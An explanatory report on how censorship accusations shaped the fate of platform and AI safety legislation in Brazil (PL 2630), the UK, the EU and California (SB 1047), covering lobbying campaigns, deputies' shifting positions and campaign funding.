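# Censorship framing and the fate of technology safety laws in Brazil, the UK, the EU and California

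## What a censorship claim says, and what the four laws require

Online safety laws require companies that run social networks, search engines or messaging apps to look for and reduce dangers in their services. Newer laws place similar duties on developers of large artificial intelligence (AI) models. Since 2020, legislators in Brazil, the United Kingdom, the European Union and California have each worked on a major bill of one kind or the other, and opponents often call such bills censorship.

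Critics have made much the same charge of censorship, with mixed success, against a Brazilian bill that was defeated and against British and EU bills that became law. In Brazil, supporters of the former president Jair Bolsonaro nicknamed the regulator planned under a platform bill, PL 2630, the "Ministry of Truth", after George Orwell's *1984*, according to *PL das Fake News mira em legislação para enquadrar Big Techs*, an article on the political news site Congresso em Foco. On 2 May 2023, a week after the lower house, the Câmara dos Deputados, had voted to speed the bill up, the deputy in charge of it asked to take it off the agenda, the house's record shows. In Britain, free speech groups and some senior Conservatives attacked a bill's rules on lawful but damaging content. The government cut most of those rules in November 2022, and Parliament passed the rest of the bill the next year.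 The European Union passed its *Digital Services Act* in 2022. *Between accusations of censorship and platform power* (2026), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, describes how right-wing critics on both sides of the Atlantic still call it a censorship law.

### Censorship as a frame

*Framing* (Entman, 1993) gives the standard account of framing in communication research. A communicator selects part of a perceived reality and makes it more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, which can define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgment and recommend a remedy. The word "censorship" can do all four by itself. The problem is lost speech, the cause is the state, the judgment is that the state abuses its power, and the remedy is to reject the law.

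Censorship framing means presenting a law mainly as a restriction on what people may say, whatever else it does. Entman stressed that what a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes, and the Brazilian bill is an example. Its rapporteur, the deputy who writes the text that goes to a vote, was Orlando Silva. In *Parecer proferido em plenário ao Projeto de Lei nº 2.630, de 2020*, Silva (2023) proposed that a platform that removed a post should have to tell the user why, hear an appeal and reverse a mistaken decision at once. Those articles protect speech against the platforms, and calling the whole bill censorship leaves them out. Supporters' frames can also omit parts of the bill. Anyone who described the same draft simply as a child protection law left out the articles that could make companies liable for what their users wrote.

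A frame can be accurate. A critic's political motive does not settle whether a clause restricts speech. Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influences the audience, because salience depends on what readers already believe. Experiments show that wording changes people's answers, but a legislator deciding on a bill also has a party, allies and voters to consider.

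### Three claims under one word

People who call a law censorship may be making any of three claims.

The narrowest claim is that the state bans speech, either by forbidding people to say something or by ordering a company to take it down. One can usually check this by reading the law. The UK government's 2025 explainer, *Online Safety Act*, lists among the Act's new crimes "sending false information intended to cause non-trivial harm". That clause restricts speech directly, so the claim is true of it, whatever one thinks of the offence. Silva's draft attached duties to crimes that other Brazilian laws already defined, so its list made no new category of statement illegal.

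A wider claim is that the state pressures companies into over-removal, meaning that they delete lawful content to avoid liability. This can happen without any official ordering a removal. A company faces a penalty if it leaves an unlawful post up. It cannot weigh every post as a court would, and wrongly deleting one does it little harm, so when in doubt it deletes. Access Now's *Settled Human Rights Standards as Building Blocks for Platform Accountability and Regulation* (2023), a digital rights critique of PL 2630, made this case in detail. The bill's list of illegal practices referred to around 40 criminal offences in six laws, many of them hard even for judges to apply. One concerned hospital staff who fail to identify a newborn correctly, which a social network could probably do little about. Access Now also recalled that Instagram had taken down images of a deadly police operation in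 Jacarezinho, in Rio de Janeiro, in 2021. The bill was not in force then, so the episode is evidence of how badly platforms can judge such material, but only indirect evidence of what the bill would have caused.

The EU dispute is about the same claim, and both sides accept that the DSA does not itself define which content is illegal. The European Commission, the EU's executive, adds that the DSA also prohibits any general obligation to monitor users. *The Digital Services Act and Online Speech in Europe*, from the Christian legal advocacy group ADF International, objects that "illegal content" therefore covers whatever breaks EU law or the law of any member state, now or in future, and calls this a "blank cheque for censorship". The objection is serious if platforms respond to the strictest national law by deleting posts across the whole EU. Finding out whether they do requires evidence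 about platforms, not just the wording of the definition. Virkkunen (2026), in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*, replied that the DSA's appeal rules had already led platforms to restore millions of pieces of content. Those rules are a real safeguard, but the restorations also mean that platforms had wrongly removed a great deal. The figure does not separate removals under the law from removals under the companies' own rules.

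The loosest claim is that any duty on a platform or an AI model is censorship, even a duty to count removals in a public report or test a model before release. Defined this broadly, the word covers every possible regulation and doesn't help anyone choose between them. A better version of the worry is that vague duties give a regulator room to hint at what it would like removed. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* describes the risks that the largest platforms must assess, which include "civic discourse" and electoral integrity, as a list of broad and ambiguous topics. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *A Clear-Eyed Look at the EU's Digital Rules* rejects the "censorship law" label as highly misleading but still asks the Commission to clear up the remaining ambiguities.

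### Five legal terms

Legal but harmful content is content that people may lawfully publish but that a regulator or platform treats as damaging. An invented clause might read: "A service must state how it treats posts that praise extreme dieting." The early British bill contained such rules. According to *U.K. government purges "legal but harmful" provisions*, a commentary from the US think tank Brookings, companies would have had to assess the risks of such material and choose one of four ways of dealing with it, including leaving it up. Critics still objected that once the government had named the material, companies would understand that it wanted less of it, even though a book or newspaper could lawfully carry the same words.

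A systemic duty requires a company to assess and reduce risks across a whole service. For example, a law might require a service to assess once a year whether its recommendation system spreads fraud, and to reduce any risk it finds. An order to delete one fraudulent advertisement by noon, by contrast, concerns a single piece of content. A single bad post does not necessarily put a company in breach of a systemic duty, so the company has less incentive to remove more than it needs to, but it has to guess how much effort will satisfy the regulator.

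A transparency rule requires a company to publish or report information but doesn't order it to change or remove any content. For example, a law might require a service to publish every six months how many posts it removed and how many it restored on appeal.

The company does have to speak, however, which raises the issue of compelled speech, a legal requirement to say or publish something. An example is a rule that services must show each new user the message "social media can damage your health." US courts may treat such a requirement as a free speech violation, and a company can try the same argument against a transparency rule. US courts are strictest with content-based rules, which apply because of what someone says. A ban on carrying false statements about the date of an election is content-based, but a ban on sending notifications to children after midnight is not, because it applies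 whatever the notifications contain. Compelled speech and content-based rules are concepts from US constitutional law, so they matter far more for California than for Brazil, Britain or the EU.

### What each law requires, or would have required

The version of PL 2630 that Silva presented on 27 April 2023 covered social networks, search engines and messaging services with more than ten million monthly users in Brazil. It would have required them to assess and reduce systemic risks, act diligently against the crimes it listed, and publish transparency reports every six months. If harm was imminent, the authorities could have opened a 30-day "security protocol", during which a company could have owed damages for user posts it knew about.

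The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* requires platforms and search services to manage the risks of illegal content and content harmful to children. The largest platforms must also offer adults optional tools for seeing less of certain lawful material, such as posts that encourage self-harm. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

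The DSA requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU to assess systemic risks at least once a year and to act on what they find. Platforms must also explain removals to users and let them appeal.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to developers of AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. It would have required them to have a written safety protocol, be able to shut a model down and, from 2026, undergo a yearly outside audit. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

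The Brazilian, British and European laws concern platforms that carry their users' speech. SB 1047 concerned developers of large AI models and did not involve removing users' posts. It affected speech mainly in two ways. The bill required developers to publish their safety protocols and audit reports, with redactions, the requirement closest to compelled speech. Its definition of critical harm also included a model "providing precise instructions" for a cyberattack, so a cautious developer might have trained its model to refuse lawful questions as well. The bill limited that risk by excluding harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

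Brazil's bill and the DSA overlap almost word for word in places. Article 7 of Silva's text would have had companies assess systemic risks from the design or functioning of their services and related systems, "including algorithmic systems", and Article 34 of the DSA uses the same wording. But Access Now noted that the DSA expressly rules out general monitoring of users, while PL 2630 did not. The group urged Brazilian lawmakers to keep the systemic duties and drop the duty of care over listed crimes. So a person could call one article of the bill a censorship risk and defend another a few lines above it, a distinction missing from the slogan about the whole bill.

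### Telling whether the charge mattered

A law's fate here means its defeat, narrowing, enactment, weaker enforcement or annulment by a court. Four questions help decide whether a censorship charge played a part in it. Did opponents make the charge? Who made it, and which amplifiers (people, companies, groups or governments that spread a framing to a larger audience) took it up? Did votes or the law's text change afterwards? What else could explain the change?

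Opponents of Brazil's planned regulator made the censorship charge, and Bolsonaro's supporters spread it on social media. Silva's version of 27 April no longer contained the regulator, but the reason he gave, as Congresso em Foco reported that week, was that he had found no consensus on which body should enforce the rules. The head of the telecommunications agency had offered to take the job, and opponents had answered that his agency lacked experience in the field. The "Ministry of Truth" nickname probably made agreement harder, but legislators can also fail to agree on a regulator without such a charge.

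The link between censorship claims and a law's fate is more convincing when the clause critics attacked is the one removed, as happened in Britain, than when a whole bill fails amid several disputes. A charge that grows loud after a law is enacted can affect only its enforcement or later amendment. Politicians' stated reasons are some evidence, although politicians choose which reasons to state. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) reported that when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he highlighted concerns about which models it covered.

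Two of the four measures are still law. Most of the British Act was in force by October 2026, with extra duties for the largest services due in 2027, according to *The Online Safety Act*, an overview by the law firm Bristows. In Brazil, Silveira, Camelo and colleagues (2024), in *Proposals to Regulate Digital Platforms In Brazil*, found that discussion of PL 2630 was inactive in December 2024, with no date set for it to resume.

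| Law | Whom it governs | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| PL 2630 (Brazil) | Large social networks, search engines and messaging services | Defeated in practice: off the agenda on 2 May 2023, inactive by December 2024 |
| Online Safety Act (UK) | Platforms with user content, and search services | Narrowed in November 2022, enacted on 26 October 2023 |
| Digital Services Act (EU) | Online platforms and search engines, with the heaviest duties on the largest | Enacted on 19 October 2022 |
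| SB 1047 (California) | Developers of very large AI models | Defeated: governor's veto on 29 September 2024 |

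## Brazil's platform bill and the week it lost its majority

Brazil's Chamber of Deputies voted 238 to 192 to fast-track PL 2630 on 25 April 2023, but it never voted on the bill itself. In the week before Orlando Silva asked the speaker, Arthur Lira, to postpone that vote, technology companies, evangelical leaders and allies of Jair Bolsonaro told Brazilians that the bill threatened free speech. Of the four measures, this is the clearest case of a bill failing soon after opponents loudly accused it of censorship. However, most of the witnesses had taken a side, and several benefited from saying that the campaign had worked.

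### Three years before the vote

Senator Vieira's original bill, *Projeto de Lei n° 2630, de 2020* (Vieira, 2020), proposed transparency rules for social networks and private messaging services to discourage people from abusing or manipulating them. The Senate approved a version in June 2020 (Digital Watch, *Brazil's Chamber of Deputies approved urgent vote on fake news law*).

Some of the earliest free speech objections came from organisations that wanted to regulate platforms, and critics at that stage could point to particular clauses that threatened speech. The first versions would have made people register an identity document and would have weakened encryption in messaging apps, according to Global Voices' *The two deaths of the 'Brazilian DSA'*, an essay by a lawyer who later campaigned for the bill. People who must identify themselves before they post, or who suspect that others can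 read their private messages, have reason to say less. ARTIGO 19 (2020), a freedom of expression organisation, examined the Senate's text against the international standard for limits on speech, under which restrictions must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim and be necessary to achieve it. In a joint letter on the site of the digital rights network APC, a group of organisations asked legislators to reject the latest draft and drop its fast track, although they welcomed transparency rules and fair procedures for moderation.

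A Chamber working group revised the bill between July and December 2021. After public hearings, the Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of more than 50 academic and civil society organisations, decided to support it, but the largest platforms did not. In February 2022, Google, Meta and Twitter published a joint letter arguing that the bill would restrict access to diverse sources of information, according to SOMO's *Brazil*, a Dutch research centre's critical account of technology lobbying.

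On 6 April 2022, supporters moved for urgency, a procedure that sends a bill to the floor without a special committee. They won 249 votes, eight short of the 257 they needed, Congresso em Foco reported. The deputy Daniel Silveira was already opposing the bill as a curb on freedom of expression, according to the Câmara dos Deputados summary of that day's session.

The bill became a major political issue again in early 2023. On 8 January, supporters of Bolsonaro, who had just lost the presidency to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace. A series of deadly attacks on schools followed. Lula's government blamed the platforms for leaving up disinformation and began working on regulation.

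The urgency motion that returned on 25 April drew 11 fewer votes than the one that had failed a year earlier. It passed because Lira required only a simple majority of those voting. *Urgência no ataque à mentira* (Medeiros, 2023), a report in the newspaper Correio Braziliense, describes a deputy asking whether the motion needed 257 votes. Lira answered that Article 154 of the house rules let him waive that threshold for three matters in each legislature. The majority in this section's title was therefore 55 percent of the deputies who voted, not a majority of all 513. That would still have been enough to pass the bill, since an ordinary bill in Brazil needs only more votes for than against, with more than half the members present. Lira said the party leaders had agreed to vote on urgency that day and then spend a week on one or two open points, such as the regulator.

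### The campaign, step by step

The press called the bill the "PL das Fake News" (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, or bill), and opponents changed this to "PL da Censura", the Censorship Bill. Agência Pública's *How Big Tech Killed Brazil's "Fake News Bill"* (2025) reports competing claims about who coined the opponents' name. By April 2023 it had reached policy papers, such as *PL da Censura ameaça a liberdade de expressão e amplia insegurança jurídica* (2023), a technical note from the liberal group Livres.

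Agência Pública, an investigative news organisation, reconstructed the companies' part in the campaign from visitor logs, document metadata, internal messages and interviews, many of them with lobbyists it does not name. It reported that Meta was organising opposition before the urgency vote. On 20 April the company's Brazilian team told its global policy team that it was working with party leaders and influential members of Congress against the measures it considered critical. Meta also met two evangelical deputies that week, Sóstenes Cavalcante and Pastor Eurico, along with the founder of the Digital Citizenship Institute, which technology trade associations support.

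At the meeting Cavalcante received a paper document, which argued that a duty to prevent potentially illegal content could lead to bans on Bible passages. According to the document, Leviticus 20:13, which prescribes death for men who have sex with men, might count as incitement to violence, and 1 Timothy 2:12, which tells women to remain silent, as gender-based violence. Agência Pública says that Meta produced the document. SOMO describes it as anonymous and cites news reports that a trade association, Câmara-e.net, claimed authorship. Câmara-e.net represents Meta and other firms and was one of the institute's backers. Both accounts link the document to Meta or an association that represents it, but they don't settle whether Meta wrote the text or only delivered it.

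By 25 April, Deltan Dallagnol, a deputy and former anti-corruption prosecutor, had posted that the bill might ban Bible verses. The evangelical outlet CPAD News repeated his list of ten passages. On the floor that day, another deputy, André Fernandes, warned the Christian community about the bill, according to the Câmara dos Deputados' *Sumário da Sessão nº 55.2023* (2023). Eli Borges, who then led the evangelical caucus, told Agência Pública that he had mobilised religious leaders across the country and that deputies had received calls.

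Borges warned that platforms facing fines in the millions would delete passages to avoid trouble. That claim is arguable, since a company that has to act against discrimination could mistake a quotation in a sermon for abuse. But it lost its qualifications as it spread. The paper for Cavalcante warned that a duty on companies could lead to bans, while the most retweeted post among Bolsonaro's supporters, by the deputy Nikolas Ferreira, said the bill equated biblical teachings with hate speech. No article of the bill did so, as the fact-checking project Comprova also concluded in Crusoé's *Projeto de lei não proíbe versículos bíblicos nas redes sociais*.

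On the morning of the urgency vote, YouTube told its creators by email, on its blog and through an internal channel that the bill could give the government control over core aspects of the platform and force it to remove much legitimate content. It asked them to speak out and to use a hashtag calling for more debate. Victor Hugo Criscuolo Boson, a law professor, told Agência Pública that companies are generally free to join a public debate, but that YouTube's appeal could amount to an abuse of economic power because creators depend on the platform for income. Medeiros reports that at a lunch with deputies the same day, TikTok's policy director directly asked them to reject urgency, and Meta's policy chief said it made no sense to rush the bill. The urgency motion still passed.

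Google escalated on 27 April with a blog post on how the bill could make the internet worse, and it bought newspaper, television and online advertising to carry the message. On 29 April Meta followed with a statement, reported by The Rio Times, that compared the bill's system to those of "anti-democratic regimes". On 1 May, a public holiday, Google wrote on its search homepage that the bill could increase confusion about what is true and false in Brazil, and that it could worsen the user's experience of the internet. Both sentences linked to Google's own posts.

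The authorities answered within a day. The National Consumer Secretariat, part of the Ministry of Justice, accused Google of misleading advertising and ordered the company to remove the content or pay 1 million reais, about US$175,000, for every hour of delay. Google denied wrongdoing and took the link down. The Supreme Court ordered Google, Meta and Spotify to remove advertisements and content attacking the bill. Deputies said in the Chamber on 2 May that Justice Alexandre de Moraes had also told the federal police to question company executives.

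The authorities had a reasonable complaint about a dominant search engine presenting its lobbying as information. Yet their orders came closer to censorship in the narrowest sense than most of the bill did, because they required companies to remove political arguments about pending legislation. That evening the deputy Daniela Reinehr, an opponent of the bill, told the Chamber that it did not need to vote on a censorship bill, since the treatment of Google that morning showed that censorship had already arrived.

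### The evening of 2 May

On Tuesday 2 May, Silva said in session that he had published his report the previous Thursday, 27 April (Câmara dos Deputados, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2023). This verbatim record shows that both his final text and the withdrawal came earlier than the dates Global Voices gives, 27 May and 2 June.

He told the Chamber that, with the planned regulator gone from the text, he had spent the day discussing other ways to enforce the law and had not had time to examine all the parties' suggestions. André Fufuca, speaking for the largest bloc, said that more than 90 amendments had just arrived for a text that many deputies did not know. The leader of another party counted more than 70. Lira then took the bill off the agenda.

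A week earlier, opponents had asked for more debate and the government's allies had pressed for speed. Now Bolsonaro's Liberal Party and his son Eduardo wanted to vote that night, while the governing Workers' Party agreed to wait. The reversal makes most sense if both sides expected the bill to lose. Cavalcante said so in the session, and Agência Pública reports that people behind the scenes understood Silva's request the same way. The opposition deputy Carlos Jordy said the government wanted time to buy votes with 10 billion reais in budget amendments. He was repeating a widely reported accusation and gave no evidence of a deal with any deputy.

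On 9 May, Telegram sent all its users in Brazil a message claiming that the law would end freedom of expression and give the government powers of censorship without prior judicial oversight. The message linked to a page that, according to SOMO, helped users send protest emails to members of Congress. It came a week after the withdrawal and so cannot have caused it, though some accounts do not separate it from the other companies' campaigns. At most, it made Silva's later negotiations harder. Also on 9 May, Lira filed a criminal complaint against representatives of Telegram and Google.

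### What the measurements can and cannot tell

Agência Pública found that Google spent more than US$350,000 on advertising against the bill between 27 April and 2 May. About $111,000 went to the newspaper Folha de S. Paulo for a full page and $72,000 to Correio Braziliense. Meta received about $112,000 and Spotify almost $35,000. Google had planned to spend another $74,000 on Spotify, but the campaign there stopped because Spotify does not allow political advertising. These sums are modest for a national campaign, but they exclude the most valuable space, Google's own homepage, which the company could use for free.

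*Integridade eleitoral e as falhas na governança das plataformas digitais* gives an idea of how much traffic that space could bring. The June 2026 slides, from NetLab UFRJ, the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro's laboratory for the study of digital platforms, show 1,082,320 visits to Google's blog on 1 May 2023 and 745,153 the next day. These counts may include several visits by one person and do not measure whether readers agreed, but they do show that Google could bring a very large audience to its argument at a day's notice.

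NetLab also tested Google's search engine that weekend. When researchers typed "PL", the search box suggested "PL da Censura" ("Censorship Bill"). A search for "PL 2630" brought up related questions, such as whether the Censorship Bill had passed. The top result was an advertisement for a post on Google's blog, under a title inviting readers to learn about the Censorship Bill. The researchers repeated the searches in ordinary and private browser windows. In a summary of its report, *The war of the platforms against PL 2630* (Laranja, 2023), the laboratory accused Google, Meta, Spotify and the media company Brasil Paralelo of running advertisements opaquely and in breach of their own terms.

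Google called the study methodologically inconsistent, and its lawyers told Brazil's competition authority that nobody could draw a serious conclusion from isolated examples without a minimally relevant or documented sample. This objection is reasonable for some of the findings. Search suggestions partly follow what other people are typing, and the nickname was already widespread, so a handful of searches cannot show that Google promoted it deliberately. But the advertisement alone is enough to show that Google bought the top position for a text that used the nickname given to the bill by its opponents. NetLab's wider conclusion, that Google had manipulated its search results, depends on treating paid placement as part of the results. The companies denied altering their systems to favour unpaid content opposing the bill.

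The opposition dominated on social networks. *Big Tech positioning boosts favorable participation to the Fake News Bill*, from FGV ECMI, the communication school of the Fundação Getulio Vargas, analysed Twitter and Facebook posts from 25 April to 2 May. Bolsonaro's supporters and a smaller group of admirers of the Lava Jato anti-corruption investigation made up about 62 percent of the Twitter profiles in the debate and received 73 percent of the interactions. The bill's defenders made up 36 percent of the profiles and received 26 percent of the interactions. "PL da Censura" was one of the core terms.

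Interactions measure how active people are, which is a poor guide to public opinion. On 2 May, one deputy cited a poll in which 78 percent of Brazilians wanted platforms to take responsibility for the content they spread. FGV ECMI also found that Google's homepage notice set off the one peak in which supporters of the bill led, as they argued that the notice proved the need for regulation. The largest peak came the following night, when opponents attacked Lira's postponement and Moraes's decision against Google.

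Agência Pública counted 203 logged visits to Congress by lobbyists between February and June 2023. They worked for companies such as Meta, Google, Microsoft, TikTok and Amazon, for trade associations, or for law firms and consultancies with technology clients. The total is probably too low, because the Senate refused to release its records, Brazil has no law requiring lobbyists to register, and company insiders said that the Chamber's log misses some visits. The log also doesn't show how many visits concerned PL 2630 rather than other bills. Document metadata links lobbyists more directly to the bill's text. In April 2022 Rebeca Mota, of the Digital Citizenship Institute, wrote at least 12 suggested amendments, which several deputies then presented. The amendments included a longer delay before the law took effect and weaker transparency duties, so part of the lobbying concerned costs and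 trade secrets rather than speech.

### The opponents' scoreboard

The best-known evidence that deputies changed their minds is an online list of every deputy's position, published by Boletim da Liberdade, a free-market news outlet that the former deputy Paulo Ganime and his wife Sara had bought in January 2023. The outlet wrote that opponents of the bill "vote for freedom" and supporters "vote for censorship", and it gave the deputies' contact details. Agência Pública reports the list's totals for 26 and 29 April, and *Brazil's Fake News Bill*, a Rio Times article by Desideri that is hostile to the bill, gives the totals for 8 May.

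| 2023 | For | Against | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April, actual vote on urgency | 238 | 192 | 83 |
| 26 April, scoreboard | 236 | 193 | 84 |
| 29 April, scoreboard | 223 | 228 | 62 |
| 8 May, scoreboard | 218 | 245 | 50 |

In three days, the number of opponents on the board rose by 35, while supporters fell by 13 and the undecided by 22, from 84 to 62. In net terms, nearly two-thirds of the new opponents came from deputies with no recorded position, and the bill lost far fewer recorded supporters than the rise in opposition suggests.

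Even 13 may be too high. The board's first count differs from the urgency vote by two supporters and one opponent, so its managers probably started from that roll call and treated each deputy's vote on urgency as a position on the bill. Eduardo Bolsonaro told the Chamber on 2 May that the two do not always match. A deputy who voted for urgency out of loyalty to party leaders and then said he disliked the bill would have appeared on the board as a lost supporter.

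Desideri describes the case of Luciano Alves, who voted for urgency without giving an opinion on the bill and was later listed on the board as neutral. If the board had first listed him as a supporter, it recorded a defection that never took place. But the pressure on him was real. After he posted a photograph of himself with Silva on Instagram, commenters demanded that he vote "no". His next post drew hundreds more comments, almost all about the vote, and he came out against the bill.

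Ganime told Desideri that the site's volunteers asked deputies directly, read their public posts and took reports from their colleagues. Sara Ganime told Agência Pública that when deputies contacted her to change their listing, she asked them to post their position first. A public post is better evidence than hearsay, but a deputy who quietly supported the bill had little reason to write to a site that would accuse him of voting for censorship. So the board may have found new opponents faster than new supporters.

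Global Voices makes a bolder claim, that at least 33 members of Congress changed their votes within a few days to oppose the bill. The Chamber never voted on the bill itself, so this must mean declared positions. If all 33 had been supporters, another 20 deputies would have had to join the bill's side for the board's count of supporters to fall by only 13. That is possible, but neither source describes it. The 33 may include deputies who had not declared a view before, in which case the figure is close to the board's count of 35 new opponents.

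On a generous reading, the board shows the bill slightly behind on 29 April and in serious trouble by 8 May. If all 513 deputies had voted, supporters would have needed 34 of the 62 undecided deputies on 29 April and 39 of the remaining 50 on 8 May. There is no count for the evening of 2 May, so the belief that the bill would have lost that night rests more on the party leaders' behaviour than on the board.

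### Other reasons to vote against it

Money divided the two sides as much as speech did. The 2021 version required platforms to pay for journalistic content, on the model of rules in Australia and Canada. Globo, Brazil's largest media group, lobbied for the bill, and its newspaper called approval an advance for civilisation. The newspaper association ANJ (2022) argued that papers had no real freedom to refuse the platforms' terms, because anything that search engines do not index might as well not exist online. A lobbyist at another company told Agência Pública that payment for news was "a matter of life or death" for Google. The provision gave Google a strong commercial reason to fight the bill and gave opponents a second slogan, "Rede Globo's Bill". On 2 May the deputy Luiz Lima told left and right that they were pawns in an economic war over advertising. Silva later discussed dropping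 payment for journalists and artists to win votes, which suggests that he thought the provision was losing him votes.

The text was also unfinished. Silva had told Medeiros that a regulator created by Congress would be legally flawed, and that many parties would resist giving the job to government bodies. Removing the oversight body therefore had a legal reason as well as a political one. But it left the bill with many duties and no settled way to enforce them, five days before the planned vote. Deputies who did not believe the censorship claims could still hesitate over that.

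The makeup of the Chamber elected in October 2022 was also a factor, as the Liberal Party was its largest party. Support fell from 249 votes for urgency to 238 before the homepage notice, the newspaper advertisements and the scoreboard appeared, so they cannot explain that drop. Moraes added to the conservatives' suspicion by visiting Congress with his own proposals on the day of the urgency vote. He wanted platforms to remove false claims about the electoral system immediately or pay a fine of 100,000 reais. Many of Bolsonaro's allies already saw him as their persecutor, and several complained on 2 May that a judge was writing the law.

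Some deputies may have found the critics' reading of the bill convincing. Livres objected that the bill gave a managing committee power to approve conduct rules for social networks, which might draw the state into running them, and that its ambiguous wording left companies and users unsure of their rights. The draft at the time of the urgency vote also created a new crime, separate from the existing offences that platforms would have had to act against. According to The Rio Times, it set one to three years in prison for promoting or financing the mass distribution of messages containing a fact known to be untrue, if they could compromise an election or cause physical harm. This clause was a direct, though narrow, restriction on speech.

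Other arguments had little to do with the text. The deputy Maurício Marcon recalled a lobbyist telling him that companies would have to check everything by hand, so a user who posted about getting married today would wait six months for approval. Silva's draft did not require companies to approve posts before publication. Bia Kicis complained that the bill would miss Discord, a chat service that people had used to plan school attacks, because it had fewer than ten million users in Brazil. She was objecting that the bill did too little, though in the same speech she warned that it would end what remained of democracy.

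Nearly everyone who credits the campaign with the defeat has a reason to do so. Lobbyists told Agência Pública that they compete for credit for killing the bill, and that stopping a bill can bring a large bonus. Ganime believed that his scoreboard had helped. Fernandes thanked the public for its mobilisation on 3 May, according to the Câmara dos Deputados record. It was easier for Silva to blame the companies than his own draft.

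Hugo Motta, who led a bloc of centre and right-wing parties, is a more useful witness. He praised Silva's work and said that Brazil should regulate platforms. He blamed the bill's failure on narratives that were often untrue and on polarisation left over from the 2022 election, which he said had together contaminated the discussion. His account is consistent with a campaign that lost the bill votes it needed, in a Chamber where its margin was thin from the start.

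### Burial

Silva kept negotiating for several weeks. The competition authority opened an antitrust investigation into Google and Meta, and the federal police began an inquiry into Google and others over the campaign. SOMO reports that both investigations closed the following year. The claim by NetLab, Lira and others that the companies abused their economic power therefore remains an accusation. The companies answered that they had exercised their own freedom of expression.

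Talks inside the government resumed in early 2024. That April Elon Musk, the owner of X, accused Moraes of censorship and of helping Lula to win the presidency. The quarrel drew attention back to the bill, and supporters hoped this would help it. Instead Lira announced that a working group would write a new bill from scratch. A text that acquires such a narrative, he told journalists, "simply does not have support". This is the clearest statement by anyone with power over the agenda that the bill failed because of its reputation, though Lira was also explaining his decision to drop it. Global Voices, which describes him as a frequent negotiating partner of the technology companies, is sceptical of his motives.

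He set up the group on 5 June 2024, 57 days after announcing it, with 20 members and 90 days to produce a proposal. Global Voices described most of the members as opponents of regulating social networks, although Silva also had a seat. By the end of the year the Chamber had abandoned PL 2630. In 2025 Congress passed a child protection law for online services and the Supreme Court widened platforms' liability for criminal content. Right-wing politicians called both the law and the ruling censorship too.

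## The UK Online Safety Act: one part removed, the rest enacted

Opponents of Brazil's bill called the whole text censorship, and it failed. Critics of the British bill applied the word mainly to a few clauses on what adults could lawfully post and read. The government deleted those clauses in November 2022, and the rest of the bill became law eleven months later.

### How the adult duties would have worked

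The government's March 2022 bill dealt with lawful content for adults separately from illegal content. *A Legal Analysis of the Impact of the Online Safety Bill* (2022), by the media law barrister Gavin Millar QC, analyses the scheme clause by clause. Index on Censorship, a British free speech organisation, and the communications agency 89up requested the opinion.

The culture secretary would first have designated certain kinds of lawful material as "priority content" harmful to adults. She could have done so only if she considered that the content posed a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of adults in the UK. Brookings lists the likely candidates as abuse, harassment, misogyny, disinformation and encouragement of self-harm or eating disorders. The largest platforms would then have had to assess how likely adults were to come across such content and state in their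 terms of service whether they would remove it, restrict access to it, stop promoting it or leave it alone. They would have had to apply those terms consistently or risk a fine from Ofcom.

A platform could have obeyed the law without deleting any lawful post, provided it gave users warnings or tools for avoiding the material. Critics expected deletions anyway, and Millar gave several reasons. Companies would have to sort content at a scale that only software can handle, and software judges intention and context badly. They would have to apply their terms to whatever they "reasonably" considered harmful, even if they were mistaken. A company that followed Ofcom's codes of practice would count as complying, so it would have a strong reason to follow them closely. The culture secretary could have influenced lawful speech both by naming the content covered and by ordering Ofcom to rewrite a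 draft code for reasons of public policy.

This is a reasonable form of the over-removal claim, but it was a prediction, and nobody has tested it because the duties never came into force.

### The campaign and its money

Index launched the campaign "Legal to Say. Legal to Type." on 23 June 2021, when the bill was still a draft. Its members included the Conservative MP David Davis, Index's chief executive Ruth Smeeth, Jim Killock of the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, and Millar. In the launch release, *Government's Online Safety Bill will be "catastrophic"* (Index on Censorship, 2021), Davis called the bill a "Censor's Charter" and invoked Orwell's *1984*. Killock warned that the threat of colossal fines, or even jail for directors, would make platforms overreact. Smeeth, who had suffered online abuse, also objected that the police would lose evidence if platforms deleted abusive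 posts.

The campaign also exaggerated. The release said the new rule "would force tech platforms to delete posts that are legal", and Index's summary of Millar's opinion described a duty to "proactively censor" potentially harmful content. Brookings called similar press reports of companies "stamping out" lawful material a misreading. The Christian advocacy group CARE circulated the opinion to its supporters. In *Top QC warns of Online Safety Bill free speech threat* (2022), it said that platforms might ban orthodox Christian beliefs about marriage that Silicon Valley found offensive. Brazilian evangelicals made a similar argument the next year, although CARE had said only that such bans might happen.

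Several of the same organisations also formed a second alliance, the Save Online Speech Coalition. Its members ranged from the free-market Adam Smith Institute to the human rights group Article 19, according to Open Rights Group's *Save Online Speech Coalition Launches*. That range made it hard for ministers to dismiss the objection as partisan.

Index named no funder for the campaign in its launch release, but its accounts show that technology companies were among its donors. The *Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 March 2022* (2023) of Writers & Scholars Educational Trust, the charity that runs Index, records £114,086 from Google, about a tenth of the group's income that year, and £10,000 from Twitter. Both gifts were unrestricted, so Index could have spent them on the campaign, though the accounts do not show whether it did. The *Trustees' Report for the Year Ended 31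 March 2023* (2023) records £265,000 from Meta, £20,000 from Google and £8,039 from Microsoft, together about 18 percent of income. Index had to spend Meta's money on analysis and advocacy about draft EU legislation on end-to-end encryption, which keeps messages readable only to sender and recipient. None of that year's restricted grants was for the British campaign. The accounts do not cover 89up's finances.

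Index says that funders cannot set its policies. The campaign's main complaint was that the bill gave Silicon Valley too much power, which would be an odd complaint for technology companies to fund. But the adult duties would have applied to Google and Meta, and deleting them suited both companies. The funding is a reason to check Index's claims against the text of the bill, which supports only some of them.

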